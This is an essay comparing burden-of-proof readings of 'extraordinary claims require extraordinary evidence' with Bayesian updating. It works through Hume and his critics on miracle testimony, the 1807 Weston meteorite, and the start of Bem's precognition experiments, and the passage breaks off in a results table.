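# Do extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence? Burden of proof and Bayesian updating compared

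## The two rules and how they differ

"Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is a maxim about how much support a surprising claim needs before anyone should accept it. The American astronomer and broadcaster Carl Sagan made it famous around 1980. Sceptics have quoted it ever since against claims of telepathy, flying saucers and miracle cures, and scientists sometimes quote it against one another.

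People who agree with the maxim can mean two different things by it. Some read it as a burden of proof, under which the ordinary explanation stands until the person proposing an extraordinary one produces evidence that meets a standard, which is higher for stranger claims. Others read it as a consequence of probability theory. On their view, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by a factor that does not depend on how strange the claim looked beforehand, and a strange claim needs stronger evidence only because it starts from worse odds. The two readings often lead to the same verdict. They lead to different ones mostly when the evidence is weak, when people disagree about which explanation is the default, or when nobody has said how improbable the claim was to begin with.

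### Where the maxim comes from

Sagan used the sentence in *Broca's Brain* (1979) while discussing levitation, alien visits, astral projection and the belief that razor blades stay sharp longer inside a pyramid. Deming (2016) points out in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* that Sagan thought people should pursue the extraordinary and judge each issue on its merits. But Sagan also wrote that "the burden of proof should fall squarely on those who make" such proposals.

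He had used the sentence before. Mullins (2015), in *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, traced it to the *Washington Post* of 16 December 1977. By then Marcello Truzzi, a sociologist who co-founded the best-known American sceptics' committee, had already published a close relative. Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012) quotes the letter of 1975 in which Truzzi wrote "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof". Truzzi compared a witness who saw two men shaking hands with a witness who saw two men floating in the air. Either might be lying, he said, but science will take the handshake on less evidence, because accepting the floating men would mean rebuilding a good part of physics. (Skepticblog puts Sagan's use of the line ahead of Truzzi's, but only by dating *Broca's Brain* to 1974, five years too early.)

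Neither man invented the idea. *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence* (O'Toole, 2021) lists versions going back to 1708, and the philosopher David Hume and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace both argued for it at length. Sceptics are not the only people who have used it. According to Skepticblog, the line appears, with "demand" for "require", in a 1911 book in favour of spirit photography, whose author believed he was supplying the extraordinary evidence.

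Sagan never defined "extraordinary". Truzzi's 1978 essay *On the Extraordinary* defines an extraordinary event as an unexpected one, which for scientific purposes means unexpected in light of current theory. Truzzi added that events can be more or less extraordinary, and that gut surprise is a poor guide to how extraordinary they are. Most people find Bigfoot more bizarre than telepathy, yet a new species of ape would hardly change zoology, while telepathy would overturn a good deal of psychology, and precognition would affect physics as well. But Truzzi gave no scale for measuring how extraordinary an event is, and Deming complains that "unexpected" merely replaces one vague word with another. The complaint is fair, because a rule that requires more evidence for stranger claims needs some account of how strange a claim is and how much more evidence it requires.

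### The null hypothesis and the bar

The burden-of-proof rule has its best-known technical form in statistical testing. The tester starts from a null hypothesis, a default claim that is usually that nothing new is going on, such as that a drug has no effect or that a psychic is guessing. Before looking at the data, the tester chooses a significance level, very often 5%. The tester then calculates a p-value from the data, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is at or below the significance level, the tester rejects the null hypothesis. Otherwise the tester keeps it, though this does not show that it is true.

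Suppose a claim starts at odds of 1 to 10,000, meaning that for every claim of this kind that is true, 10,000 are false. A laboratory has a test that comes out positive half the time if the claim is true and one time in twenty if it is false. The test comes out positive, with a p-value of 5%, so the laboratory can report a significant finding.

If the same test were run on 10,001 such claims, one true and the rest false, about 500 of the false ones would test positive, and the true one would have an even chance of doing so. Among positive results, false claims would therefore outnumber true ones by about a thousand to one. The 5% is the probability of a positive result if the claim is false, so it is a mistake to read it as the probability that the claim is false given a positive result.

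The p-value also doesn't depend on how well the claim predicts the data. If true claims also tested positive only one time in twenty, a positive result would not be evidence either way, but its p-value would still be 5%. The likelihood ratio accounts for both probabilities. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here that is 50% divided by 5%, or 10. When a claim leaves some quantity open, such as the size of an effect, statisticians average the likelihood ratio over the quantity's possible values and call the result a Bayes factor. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether p-values measure evidence at all. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) cites the American Statistical Association's statement that a p-value on its own is not a good measure of evidence.

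A tester can set the bar on the likelihood ratio instead. With a bar of 20, the tester will wrongly reject at most 5% of true null hypotheses, the same limit as at the 5% level. To see why, suppose that the null hypothesis fixes the probability of every possible outcome. To find the average likelihood ratio when the null hypothesis is true, multiply each outcome's ratio by its probability under the null hypothesis, then add up the results. That probability is also the ratio's denominator, so it cancels, leaving the sum of the outcomes' probabilities under the claim, which is 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 20 at most 5% of the time, because otherwise its average would be above 1.

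Chugg and colleagues show that this guarantee holds even if the tester checks the running total after every observation and stops whenever it looks good, which ordinary p-values do not allow. In practice, the threshold of 20 is also stricter than the usual 5% level. For a measurement with bell-shaped error, a result 1.96 standard deviations from the null prediction just reaches the 5% level, but it is at most about 7 times as likely under any rival value as under the null.

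Both of these bars are the same for all claims, which is attractive because nobody has to decide how strange a claim is before testing it. The maxim seems to require a bar that rises with how extraordinary the claim is. Truzzi held that the evidence must be proportional to the extraordinariness of the claim. He reports that parapsychologists often protested that their controls were already stricter than those in most of experimental psychology, and that the critic's proper reply was "Of course!" More recently, Weinberg's *Do extraordinary claims really require extraordinary evidence?* restated Sagan's maxim in the same way, with the required strength of evidence rising in proportion to the implausibility of the claim. We still need to work out how high the bar should be for a given claim.

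### Odds, logarithms and the word "linear"

The rival rule starts from Bayes' theorem, which relates the probability of a claim before and after some evidence. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence. The theorem says:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

The same holds for the claim's denial, not-H:

P(not-H given E) = P(E given not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E)

Divide the first line by the second. P(E), which is usually the awkward part to estimate, drops out, and three ratios remain:

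posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on the claim before counting the evidence in question, and the posterior odds are the odds after counting it.

Weinberg works through an example by counting cases. Homer is often late for work. Heavy traffic causes 98% of his delays and alien abduction causes 2%, and he reports the true cause 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 late arrivals, he will blame aliens 68 times and be right in 19 of them, or 28%. The odds form gives the same result. The prior odds of abduction are 2 to 98, and Homer's report has a likelihood ratio of 95 to 5, or 19, so the posterior odds are 38 to 98, which is a probability of 28%. His report is strong evidence of abduction, but traffic is still the more likely cause.

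Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The last term is the weight of evidence. Each independent finding adds its own weight to the total, and that weight is the same whether the claim started out likely or absurd. The updating is linear in this sense, although "linear updating" is not a standard term and a statistician would just say Bayesian updating. The probability of a claim does not rise in a straight line, as the laboratory's claim shows when independent tests keep giving positive results, each with a likelihood ratio of 10.

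| Findings | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds on the claim | Log of the odds (base 10) | Probability | Fixed bar at 20 | Sliding bar at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 10,000 | −4 | 0.01% | keep null | keep null |
| 1 | 10 | 1 to 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% | keep null | keep null |
| 2 | 100 | 1 to 100 | −2 | 1% | accept claim | keep null |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 to 10 | −1 | 9% | accept claim | keep null |
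| 4 | 10,000 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% | accept claim | accept claim |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10 to 1 | 1 | 91% | accept claim | accept claim |

The logarithm of the odds rises by one with each finding. The probability hardly moves at first, jumps from 9% to 50% with the fourth finding, and then levels off near 100%. The fourth finding is exactly as strong as the first, though it looks decisive because it changes the probability much more.

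With a fixed bar at 20, the tester keeps the null hypothesis after one finding and drops it after two, when the odds on the claim are still only 1 to 100. Evidence that just reached the bar would raise the starting odds of 1 to 10,000 to only 1 to 500, and the tester would accept a claim that is almost certainly false. The sliding bar in the last column requires a combined ratio of 10,000 for this claim, because it started at 1 to 10,000 and the tester wants at least even odds. After three findings, the tester using this bar still keeps the null hypothesis. A person who updates linearly has by then reached a probability of about 9% and does not believe the claim either.

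The calculation depends heavily on the results being independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the laboratory's equipment has a fault that turns every test positive, whether the claim is true or false. If the claim is false, three positive results now have a probability of about 1.01%, nearly all of it from the fault. If the claim is true, the probability is about 13.4%. The combined likelihood ratio is then roughly 13, instead of the 1,000 given by simple multiplication, and the odds on the claim are near 1 to 760. Three positive results from three unconnected laboratories would be much stronger evidence than three from this one. People who apply Bayes' theorem to real disputes misjudge independence at least as often as they misjudge the prior, and the mistake nearly always makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

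### When the two rules agree exactly

The match between the sliding bar and linear updating in the table is no accident. Let O be the prior odds on a claim, L the likelihood ratio of all the evidence taken together, and T the posterior odds that a person requires before accepting anything. Set the sliding bar at T divided by O. Under the burden-of-proof rule, the person accepts the claim when

L ≥ T / O

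The prior odds are a positive number, so multiplying both sides by O leaves the inequality as it was:

L × O ≥ T

L × O is the posterior odds, so the person accepts the claim exactly when the posterior odds reach T, which is also when a Bayesian with the same standard accepts it. This is true whatever the claim is about.

The maxim is a theorem if it means that the evidence required rises as a claim's stated prior probability falls. We can then answer Truzzi's question of how much more evidence a stranger claim needs, since a claim that starts out ten times less likely needs a likelihood ratio ten times larger. Being 95% sure of the claim in the example, which means odds of 19 to 1, requires a combined likelihood ratio of 190,000, or six findings like the laboratory's.

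The formula can also be used to work out a person's prior from the evidence he demands. If a critic says that only a ratio of 190,000 would persuade him, and that he would then be 95% sure, his prior odds must be 1 to 10,000. A tester with a fixed bar of 20 ends up at odds of 20 to 1 on a claim that began at evens, but at 1 to 500 on the claim in the example. In Bayesian terms, the fixed bar amounts to a lower standard of certainty for stranger claims, which is the opposite of what Sagan had in mind. Its defenders can reply that it was never meant to yield a degree of belief. It limits the share of true null hypotheses that testers wrongly reject, and it does so without requiring anyone to agree on a prior, which is useful when agreement is unlikely.

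The proof leaves out one case. If someone gives a claim prior odds of zero, no amount of evidence can meet the bar, and under either rule that person can never change their mind. Bayesians usually advise reserving zero for contradictions.

### Where they can still part

The theorem covers only the moment of acceptance, and it assumes that both parties weigh all the evidence together. In practice, people often compare each new finding with the threshold separately. Each of the laboratory's findings has a ratio of 10. A reader who requires 20 could reject and forget a hundred such findings one by one, while a person who updates linearly would reach even odds by the fourth. The burden-of-proof rule does not require people to forget earlier findings, and Truzzi explicitly warned against doing so. He wrote that a plausible report of an extraordinary event may fall short of proof but should still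 leave the sceptic less sceptical, and that "unproved" does not mean "disproved". Still, the rule in its everyday form allows only two verdicts, so it is easy to treat a finding that does not change the verdict as "no evidence".

The two rules also differ in whether the choice of default matters. It makes no difference under linear updating, because odds of 1 to 10 on a claim are the same as odds of 10 to 1 on its denial. Under a burden of proof, it can decide the outcome. If the required odds are again 19 to 1, neither side can meet the burden while the odds lie between 1 to 19 and 19 to 1, so whichever side holds the default keeps it. The laboratory's claim is at even odds after four findings, so the outcome depends entirely on which hypothesis someone chose as the null. That choice is usually obvious in a laboratory, but in a public argument both sides tend to think that the other is making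 the claim and so bears the burden.

Truzzi saw a version of this problem among his fellow sceptics. Some critics of parapsychology argued that if fraud could have produced a result, one should presume that it had. He objected that no evidence could overturn such a presumption. A Bayesian would instead account for the possibility of fraud, because fraud and error can produce a positive result even when the claim is false. They therefore limit the likelihood ratio, just as the faulty equipment did. The more common fraud is in the field, the lower that limit, and researchers can investigate how common it is.

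Most of the argument over an extraordinary claim should be about its prior, and the maxim makes that argument easy to avoid. In 2007 a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid had struck North America 12,900 years ago and set off the cold period known as the Younger Dryas. Two other geologists, Pinter and Ishman, answered that this was an extraordinary claim and required extraordinary evidence. Deming uses the episode as his example of how the maxim goes wrong. In his view the evidence was already considerable, since layers of that age contained glass and carbon spherules, raised levels of iridium, and burnt material consistent with widespread fires. Whether or not he is right about the impact, the maxim alone doesn't show whether a critic thinks such an impact was very improbable to begin with or thinks spherules and iridium are weak evidence for one. Those objections need different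 answers. If both sides stated a prior and a likelihood ratio, readers could at least see which number they disagreed about.

Deming's remedy is to reserve the word "extraordinary" for claims that directly contradict a huge number of observations of the same thing. A stone that hovers when released is extraordinary, but a flying machine was not, even when every heavy object anyone had dropped had fallen, because stones have no engines or wings. He also says that if even one parameter of an experiment changes, earlier failures no longer count. That seems too generous, since every new perpetual-motion machine differs in some parameter from the last one, and a sensible person still counts the earlier failures against it, perhaps with less weight. A prior can include this partial relevance, which is impossible under a definition that only counts identical cases.

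None of this explains where the prior odds of 1 to 10,000 came from. Weinberg assumes the 2% in his example, and acknowledges that in real life nobody knows a claim's plausibility accurately and people argue about it. Sagan (1987), in *The Burden of Skepticism*, guessed in passing that a new idea turns out to be valid "maybe once in a hundred cases". Taken literally, that is a prior of 1 to 99, and two findings like the laboratory's would raise it to slightly better than even odds, whereas the claim in the example needed four to reach even odds. Two extra findings are therefore enough to make up for a hundredfold disagreement about the prior, which is reassuring when findings are easy to obtain. When the evidence comes from a single past event that can't be repeated, the argument about the prior may never end. Stating a number confidently can hide that disagreement as well as a slogan can.

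Truzzi noticed that claimants often came to believe that nothing would ever convince their critics. If a critic states his standard of evidence as a number in advance, it has the practical merit that everybody will notice if he later raises it.

### Evidence, belief and action

Much of the disagreement about the maxim comes from confusing three questions: what the evidence shows, what to believe, and what to do. After the laboratory's third finding, the evidence strongly favours the claim, by 1,000 to 1, but the claim still has about a 91% probability of being false. It would be foolish to rewrite the textbooks, but probably just as foolish not to pay for a fourth test. The likelihood ratio, which needs no prior, answers the first question. Answering the second requires combining that ratio with a prior to get the posterior odds. The third also depends on how harmful each kind of error would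 be, so two people with identical beliefs can reasonably act differently.

Someone who says "there is no evidence" after those three findings has answered the first question, about the evidence, with an answer to the second, about what to believe. The opposite mistake, treating strong evidence as if it settled what to believe, is just as common.

Sagan kept the questions apart better than many who quote him. People often asked him whether there was intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. He would reply that he would be astonished if there were none, given the number of places where it might have arisen, but that there was no compelling evidence for it yet. His listeners took this for evasion and pressed him for his gut feeling, but it was coherent to report a high prior and hardly any evidence. He added that it is fine to reserve judgment until the evidence is in. A strict Bayesian would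 find that odd, since a Bayesian always has some odds. Sagan's first answer suggests that he did too, and that he was reserving only a public verdict.

Sagan was also clear that action can come in stages. In 1965 Soviet scientists called a press conference to announce that a distant radio source, CTA-102, was varying regularly. By Sagan's account, they did so because they thought the source was an alien civilisation. It was a quasar. In 1967 radio astronomers at Cambridge detected a source that pulsed with astonishing regularity. They called it LGM-1 among themselves, for "little green men", but held no press conference, and it turned out to be a pulsar, the collapsed remnant of a star. For a strange signal, Sagan recommended calling other observatories and asking them to point their telescopes at the same patch of sky. This takes little effort, so it is worth doing even when an alien origin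 is far too unlikely to believe. If the signal comes from an instrument fault or a passing aircraft, the other telescopes will probably not see it.

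## Witnesses to miracles and to stones falling from the sky

A reported miracle is over before most people hear of it, so other observers cannot check it. The evidence is usually the word of those who say they saw it. British writers argued for much of the eighteenth century about how far such testimony can outweigh everything else people know. The most famous contribution is Hume's essay *Of Miracles*, first published in 1748.

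### Hume's argument

Hume begins by arguing that experience is our only guide in reasoning about facts, and that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". If a hundred trials have gone one way and fifty the other, he expects the more common result with some doubt, but he is fairly sure of it if only one trial has gone the other way. Hume thinks we trust witnesses from experience too, because their reports have usually matched the facts, and we trust them less when they are few, contradict one another or stand to gain.

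When a witness reports something that seldom happens, our experience of witnesses supports the report, but our experience of the world counts against it. Each weakens the other, so testimony becomes less convincing as the event becomes more unusual. A miracle is the extreme case because Hume defines it as a violation of a law of nature, and he thinks only uniform experience can establish such a law. The case against a miracle is therefore as complete as any argument from experience can be. He concludes that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself. If someone tells him that a dead man has come back to life, he asks whether that is more probable than the speaker lying or being deceived.

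In the second half of the essay, Hume argues that no actual testimony has ever passed this test. He says no miracle has been done in public and reported by enough educated witnesses with reputations to lose. He adds that people enjoy wonders and that a believer may lie for a holy cause. He also argues that miracle stories are most common among what he calls "ignorant and barbarous nations" and become rarer in accounts of more recent times. Finally, he argues that the miracles claimed by each religion count as evidence against those of every other.

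Under Hume's test, a stranger event needs testimony that is less likely to be false. If people apply the test after counting all the evidence, it requires that the miracle more likely happened than not, and a Bayesian with the same standard will accept the same miracles. But the test doesn't specify how improbable a miracle is to begin with or how often people falsely report one.

### The winning lottery number

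Richard Price, a minister who had arranged the posthumous publication of Thomas Bayes's essay on probability, answered Hume in 1767. *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), by the philosopher of science John Earman, reprints Price's reply and later calculations by Laplace and the English mathematician Charles Babbage.

Price pointed out that people constantly believe reports of very improbable events. The odds against any particular lottery result are enormous, yet almost everyone believes the result printed in a newspaper, even if the newspaper is often wrong. If readers rejected every report of an event less probable than a newspaper error, they would reject every lottery result, though most of those reports are true.

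Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and a newspaper prints the right winning number 99% of the time. When it makes a mistake, it is equally likely to print any of the other numbers. Today it reports that ticket 482,913 has won. The prior odds on that ticket were 1 to 999,999. If the ticket won, the probability of this report is 0.99. If it lost, the newspaper must have made a mistake and also landed on this number out of 999,999 wrong ones, which has a probability of 0.01 divided by 999,999. The posterior odds are therefore

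1/999,999 × 0.99 / (0.01/999,999) = 99

or 99 to 1. The number 999,999 cancels, so the answer would be the same with a hundred tickets or a billion. A larger lottery makes each ticket less likely to win, but it makes a false report of that ticket rarer by the same factor. The likelihood ratio here is about 99 million. The lottery therefore satisfies the maxim, because a line of newsprint really is extraordinary evidence about which ticket won.

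Price concluded too much from such cases. He held that improbability alone never weakens an honest witness's report. In one example, a ball is drawn from a heap of 99 white balls and one black, and a witness who mistakes the color one time in ten reports that it is black. Price put the odds at nine to one that the ball was black. But in 1,000 such draws, the witness would correctly report about 9 black balls and mistake about 99 white balls for black, so his reports of black would be right only one time in twelve.

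Laplace compared two reports from a witness who lies one time in ten. In the first, the witness says that number 79 was drawn from an urn containing a thousand numbers. If he has no reason to prefer one false number to another, the probability that he is right is 90%. In the second, he reports a white ball from an urn with 999 black balls and one white. The probability that he is right is then below 1%, because whenever he lies about a black ball, he reports a white one. Laplace also gave the first witness a stake in number 79, so that he would name it in one lie out of nine. That change alone reduced the probability of a true report from 90% to 7.5%.

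A miracle report is usually more like the report of the white ball, or of the number with money on it. People who are mistaken or lying tell of healings and resurrections far more often than of equally improbable events that nobody wants to hear about. The improbability of a resurrection therefore does not make false reports of one rarer, so it still counts against the report. Price partly saw this. He said that we would doubt a man who reported that the first number drawn was the one his friends had bet on, but would believe a stranger who knew nothing of the bet. Earman adds that no general answer covers all miracles, because the answer depends on what else the witness might have seen and reported.

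### Adding witnesses

Several witnesses who agree can make a claim credible when one witness could not. Laplace imagined two witnesses, one truthful nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten, who both say that number 2 was drawn from an urn. The odds that they are right are 21 to 1 if the urn holds only two numbers, but 2,079 to 1 if it holds a hundred, because two liars who have not conferred would rarely choose the same wrong number.

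Babbage used this effect against Hume in the 1830s. He accepted Hume's test and calculated how many witnesses it would take to pass it. First he needed a prior, and he took one from uniform experience. If something has happened on each of m occasions, and every underlying rate seemed equally likely at the start, the probability of an exception next time is 1 in m + 2. After a trillion deaths without a return to life, the prior odds on a resurrection are about 1 to a trillion. (This is a definite answer to the question of where priors come from, but it ignores everything that physiology has to say about why the dead stay dead.)

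Babbage imagined witnesses who each tell ten truths for every falsehood, which gives each a likelihood ratio of 10. Twelve of them bring the odds of the miracle to about even, and a thirteenth makes them ten to one in favour. On a stricter reading of Hume, the probability that the testimony is false must be lower than the prior probability of the miracle. Babbage found that 25 witnesses would meet that standard. He concluded that enough independent witnesses can establish any miracle, provided that each tells the truth more often than not.

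Earman shows that the argument requires even less than this. Each witness only has to be more likely to report the miracle if it happened than if it didn't. Suppose a witness would report it 90% of the time if it happened and 60% of the time if it didn't. Such a witness is very unreliable, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but 69 of them, if independent, would outweigh odds of a trillion to one against the miracle.

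The weak point in Babbage's argument is the assumption that the witnesses are independent. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that they share a source, such as an illusion or an agreed story, in which case they would all report the miracle whether or not it happened. The table gives the likelihood ratio of their unanimous testimony with and without this possibility.

| Witnesses who all agree | Likelihood ratio if certainly independent | With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared source |
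|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 640 |
| 13 | 10 trillion | 290 |
| 25 | 10 followed by 24 zeros | 93 |
| 100 | 10 followed by 99 zeros | 1.07 |

With the doubt included, Babbage's 25 witnesses leave the odds on a resurrection worse than 1 to 10 billion. After the fourth witness, each additional one who agrees weakens the case. Independent people who are each wrong one time in eleven should sometimes disagree, so if a hundred of them all agree, they probably had a common source. More reliable witnesses would remove this effect, but they could never raise the likelihood ratio above 1,000. To overcome odds of a trillion to one, we would have to be surer than a trillion to one that the witnesses had no common source, and I doubt anyone has ever been that sure about a group of people.

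Babbage knew that his result covered only independent witnesses. He wrote that nobody had yet collected enough facts about collusion to treat it mathematically. But witnesses can lose their independence without colluding, because people in one crowd can share an expectation, watch in the same poor light and talk to each other afterwards.

### Earman's case against Hume and the replies

Earman objects that Hume wanted an argument that would spare people the work of examining miracle reports. Earman himself finds nothing attractive in Christian doctrine and expects most or all of these reports to fail under examination.

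Earman considers two readings of Hume's "proof" from uniform experience and thinks neither works. If uniform experience makes a law of nature certain, then an exception has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. Physicists do not reason this way. They have observed vast numbers of protons without seeing one decay, and they still spend money on experiments to look for it. If uniform experience makes the law only very probable, enough testimony can overcome it, and Hume's test only requires testimony to make a miracle more probable than not before we believe it. Hume's contemporary George Campbell had already called this conclusion perfectly true and perfectly insignificant.

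Hume's defenders can answer the first charge from his own text. Hume imagined that writers in every language agreed that the whole earth had been dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, and that travellers brought back the same tradition from everywhere. He said philosophers should then accept the darkness as certain. But he would not believe the whole court and parliament if they swore that Queen Elizabeth had died, spent a month buried and returned to rule for three years. Parsons, in *Hume on Miracles*, takes Hume to deny only that testimony can prove a miracle well enough to found a religion on it. One of Hume's revisions gives some support to a modest reading. Early editions said that no testimony for a miracle "can ever possibly" amount to a probability. In 1768, the year after Price's reply, Hume changed this to "has ever".

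This reply saves Hume from dogmatism, but it turns his argument into a claim about how often people falsely report religious miracles. Such a claim needs data, and Earman fairly complains that Hume only briefly discusses a few famous cases. Earman suspects that people at faith-healing meetings are too caught up in the occasion to be even minimally reliable witnesses, but he says that this is his opinion and that only detailed investigation could confirm it.

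The charge of triviality seems weaker to me. A tautology is worth stating if clever people reason as though it were false, as Price did when he left out how rare black balls were and gave the black ball odds of nine to one.

Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, gives witnesses more credit than Earman does. Most of what we call uniform experience is other people's testimony. A long run of agreeing reports suggests both that exceptions are rare and that reporters seldom make mistakes, and in Palonen's model the rates of exceptions and mistakes fall together. A single report of an exception therefore has about a 50% probability of being true, however long the run.

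The result depends on the assumption that people are no more likely to report a rare event falsely than a common one. A million accurate reports of ordinary funerals are little help in estimating how often people falsely report resurrections. Palonen also adds known false reports of the rare event to the calculation. Three of them reduce the probability to about 20%, which Palonen considers a modest effect. But when there are very many ordinary reports, the probability is about 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of known false reports, so fifty false reports would reduce it to about 2%. Many reported miracles have been exposed as false, so on this model Hume was right to mention them.

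### When the claim is itself the evidence

The economist Robin Hanson has reversed Sagan's maxim, arguing that extraordinary claims are extraordinary evidence. People rarely say astonishing things in earnest without good reason, so hearing one should move us a long way towards believing it. *Strong evidence is common*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the everyday example of someone who tells you "I can juggle". Most people can't juggle, but very few of those who can't would say that they can.

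The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that stranger claims are stronger evidence, but that their strength grows more slowly than their improbability. One of his examples was a report of coffee that violated the conservation of energy, a lie he had never heard anyone tell. Suppose that only one person in a million would falsely report this, and that half of those who really saw it would report it. The likelihood ratio is then 500,000. If the prior odds against such coffee are 10 to the power of 15 to 1, the report still leaves them at two billion to one.

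Hanson answered that people mostly need the maxim on topics where false claims are common. He and Yudkowsky emphasised different parts of the same formula, and which part matters more depends on the example. Self-heating coffee is hard to believe because its prior is low. A ghost story is weak evidence mainly because so many sincere people tell ghost stories, whatever prior one gives to ghosts. In the lottery, the prior and the rate of false reports fall together, so Hanson's argument holds fully there.

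His argument also depends on how the claim reached the listener. If one person in a million would falsely make a particular claim in a given year, eight billion people will make about 8,000 false claims a year. When a trusted colleague makes the claim over lunch, the one-in-a-million figure is roughly the right one to use. But a newspaper that searches the world for astonishing stories will always find someone making the claim, so its report that someone did is hardly evidence.

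### Stones from the sky

Reports of stones falling from the sky once looked much like reports of miracles. They often came from country people, and nobody could repeat the event. In December 1807 a fireball exploded over Weston, Connecticut, and scattered stones across the countryside. Two Yale professors, Benjamin Silliman and James Kingsley, investigated and concluded that the stones had come from the fireball. In the popular version of the story, President Thomas Jefferson scoffed that he would sooner believe two Yankee professors were lying than that stones fell from the sky.

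Jefferson probably never said it. *Who is the liar now?*, an article from Monticello, the museum at Jefferson's house, traces the remark to an 1874 address by Silliman's son, almost 67 years after the event. The son wrote only that Jefferson "is reported to have said" it, and he described the wording as Hume's well-known language. The museum's writer could not find the passage the son meant, but it is presumably the one about the dead man, in which Hume weighs the chance of a lie against the chance of a miracle.

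Still, the story may not be entirely invented. In *Cosmic Debris*, the historian John Burke (1986) cites Samuel Latham Mitchill, who had received a specimen and an account of the fall soon after it happened. A senator borrowed both to show Jefferson at dinner, and reported back that Jefferson had said "it is all a lie." This testimony is second-hand, but it is better evidence than an anecdote from 1874.

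Jefferson gave his considered view in a letter of 15 February 1808 to Daniel Salmon, who owned one of the stones. He wrote that we should not deny everything we cannot explain, but that facts without analogy in the known laws of nature need "proofs proportioned to their difficulty". The standard of proof therefore rises as a claim becomes harder to reconcile with those laws. He advised weighing how far the phenomenon conflicted with everything observed before, how strong the testimony was, and how easily the senses err. A Bayesian would put the first into the prior and the other two into the likelihood ratio. Jefferson admitted that it might be hard to explain how the stone had got to where Salmon found it, but asked whether it was any easier to explain how it had got into the clouds. He hoped that qualified people would establish the facts.

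Qualified people had already done much of this. According to the Linda Hall Library, investigators in France first documented in 1803 that stones fall from the sky. The stones had fallen at L'Aigle in Normandy, where the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot studied the shower. Silliman and Kingsley did similar work at Weston. Meteorite Gallery (2014) reproduces a report in which the investigators list six places where stones fell. The farthest were nine or ten miles apart, on a line close to the meteor's course. The three main places matched the three loud explosions people had heard.

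This evidence was valuable because it did not depend much on anyone's honesty. The townspeople had a motive to exaggerate because they were breaking up the stones and selling them, as the New England Historical Society's *The Weston Meteorite of 1807 Brings Scientific Research to America* recounts. But a farmer who invented a falling stone to sell would be unlikely to place it on the track of the fireball, and could not have given it the right texture. Even if a hundred witnesses had shared an illusion or agreed on a story, that would not explain the round grains Silliman found in the stones, which he knew did not occur in earthly rocks. He also made a chemical analysis, which the Weston Historical Society's *Weston Meteorite* describes as the first of a meteorite in the United States and among the first anywhere.

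### Does the maxim protect orthodoxy?

Meteorites are a natural example for critics of the maxim. Deming says the maxim can suppress innovation and maintain orthodoxy. The psychologist Etzel Cardeña argues that many of the discoveries that changed science looked extraordinary at first and might never have been accepted if scientists had insisted on extraordinary evidence.

The meteorite case supports part of this charge. Suppose that two readers in the 1790s both gave falling stones prior odds of 1 to 10,000, and that the farmers' reports they had heard had a combined likelihood ratio of 100, after allowing for folklore. The first reader counted the reports, so his odds rose to 1 to 100. He remained unconvinced but would have welcomed an investigation. The second reader dismissed each report as too weak to meet the burden of proof. Now a careful inquiry supplies a likelihood ratio of 1,000.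 The first reader reaches odds of 10 to 1 in favour of falling stones. The second reaches only 1 to 10 and goes on disbelieving longer than he should, because he discarded the weak evidence.

The first reader's initial disbelief was reasonable, even though stones do fall from the sky. Cardeña's examples are all claims that turned out to be true, and a fair test of the maxim would also count the equally strange claims that turned out to be false. If Sagan's guess of one valid idea in a hundred is roughly right, a person who starts by doubting all hundred will be wrong about one of them for a while and right about the other 99. The harm from that one error depends on how long it lasts, which depends on whether anyone looks for better evidence.

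A prior can still be lower than the evidence available at the time justifies. Hume said that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost "reasoned justly", because nothing in his experience resembled it. Price thought the prince should have considered how little of the world he had observed. Earman adds that the prince must have seen molten metal harden as it cooled, which should have given him a hint about water. The prince had good grounds for confidence about how water behaves in warm weather, but much weaker grounds when it came to a Moscow winter. He could reasonably doubt the first traveller's report, as long as reports from a few more travellers could change his mind.

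By this standard, Jefferson's caution would have been sensible in 1790 but was out of date in 1808. When he wrote to Salmon, the French evidence was five years old and the Weston report had been in print for seven weeks. In March, the American Philosophical Society, of which Jefferson was president, heard Silliman's chemical analysis.

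## Experiments that seemed to show precognition

Precognition, the supposed ability to sense events before they happen, is easier to study than miracles or falling stones because researchers can test for it in a laboratory whenever they like. The other two come without warning, so the evidence for them depends on who happened to be there. In 2011 a leading psychology journal published nine tests of precognition by Daryl Bem, a social psychologist at Cornell University. Eight succeeded by the usual statistical standard, and his best-known critics concluded that psychologists needed a better standard.

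### Nine experiments run backwards

In *Feeling the Future*, Bem (2011) tested familiar psychological effects with the order of events reversed, so that participants responded before the thing that was supposed to influence them. In the first experiment, 100 students saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the side only after the guess. When the picture was erotic, the students picked the right curtain 53.1% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. With other pictures they scored 49.8%.

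In the eighth experiment, students saw 48 words and then typed as many as they could remember. The computer then picked 24 of the words at random for them to practise. In the earlier recall test, the students had remembered slightly more of these 24 words than of the other 24.

| Experiment | What participants were supposed to do | Participants | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guess where an erotic picture will appear | 100 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
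| 2 | Prefer the image that avoids an unpleasant picture | 150 | 0.20 | 0.009 |
| 3 | Judge a picture faster if a matching word will follow | 100 | 0.26 | 0.007 |
| 4 | The same, with different words | 100 | 0.23 | 0.014 |
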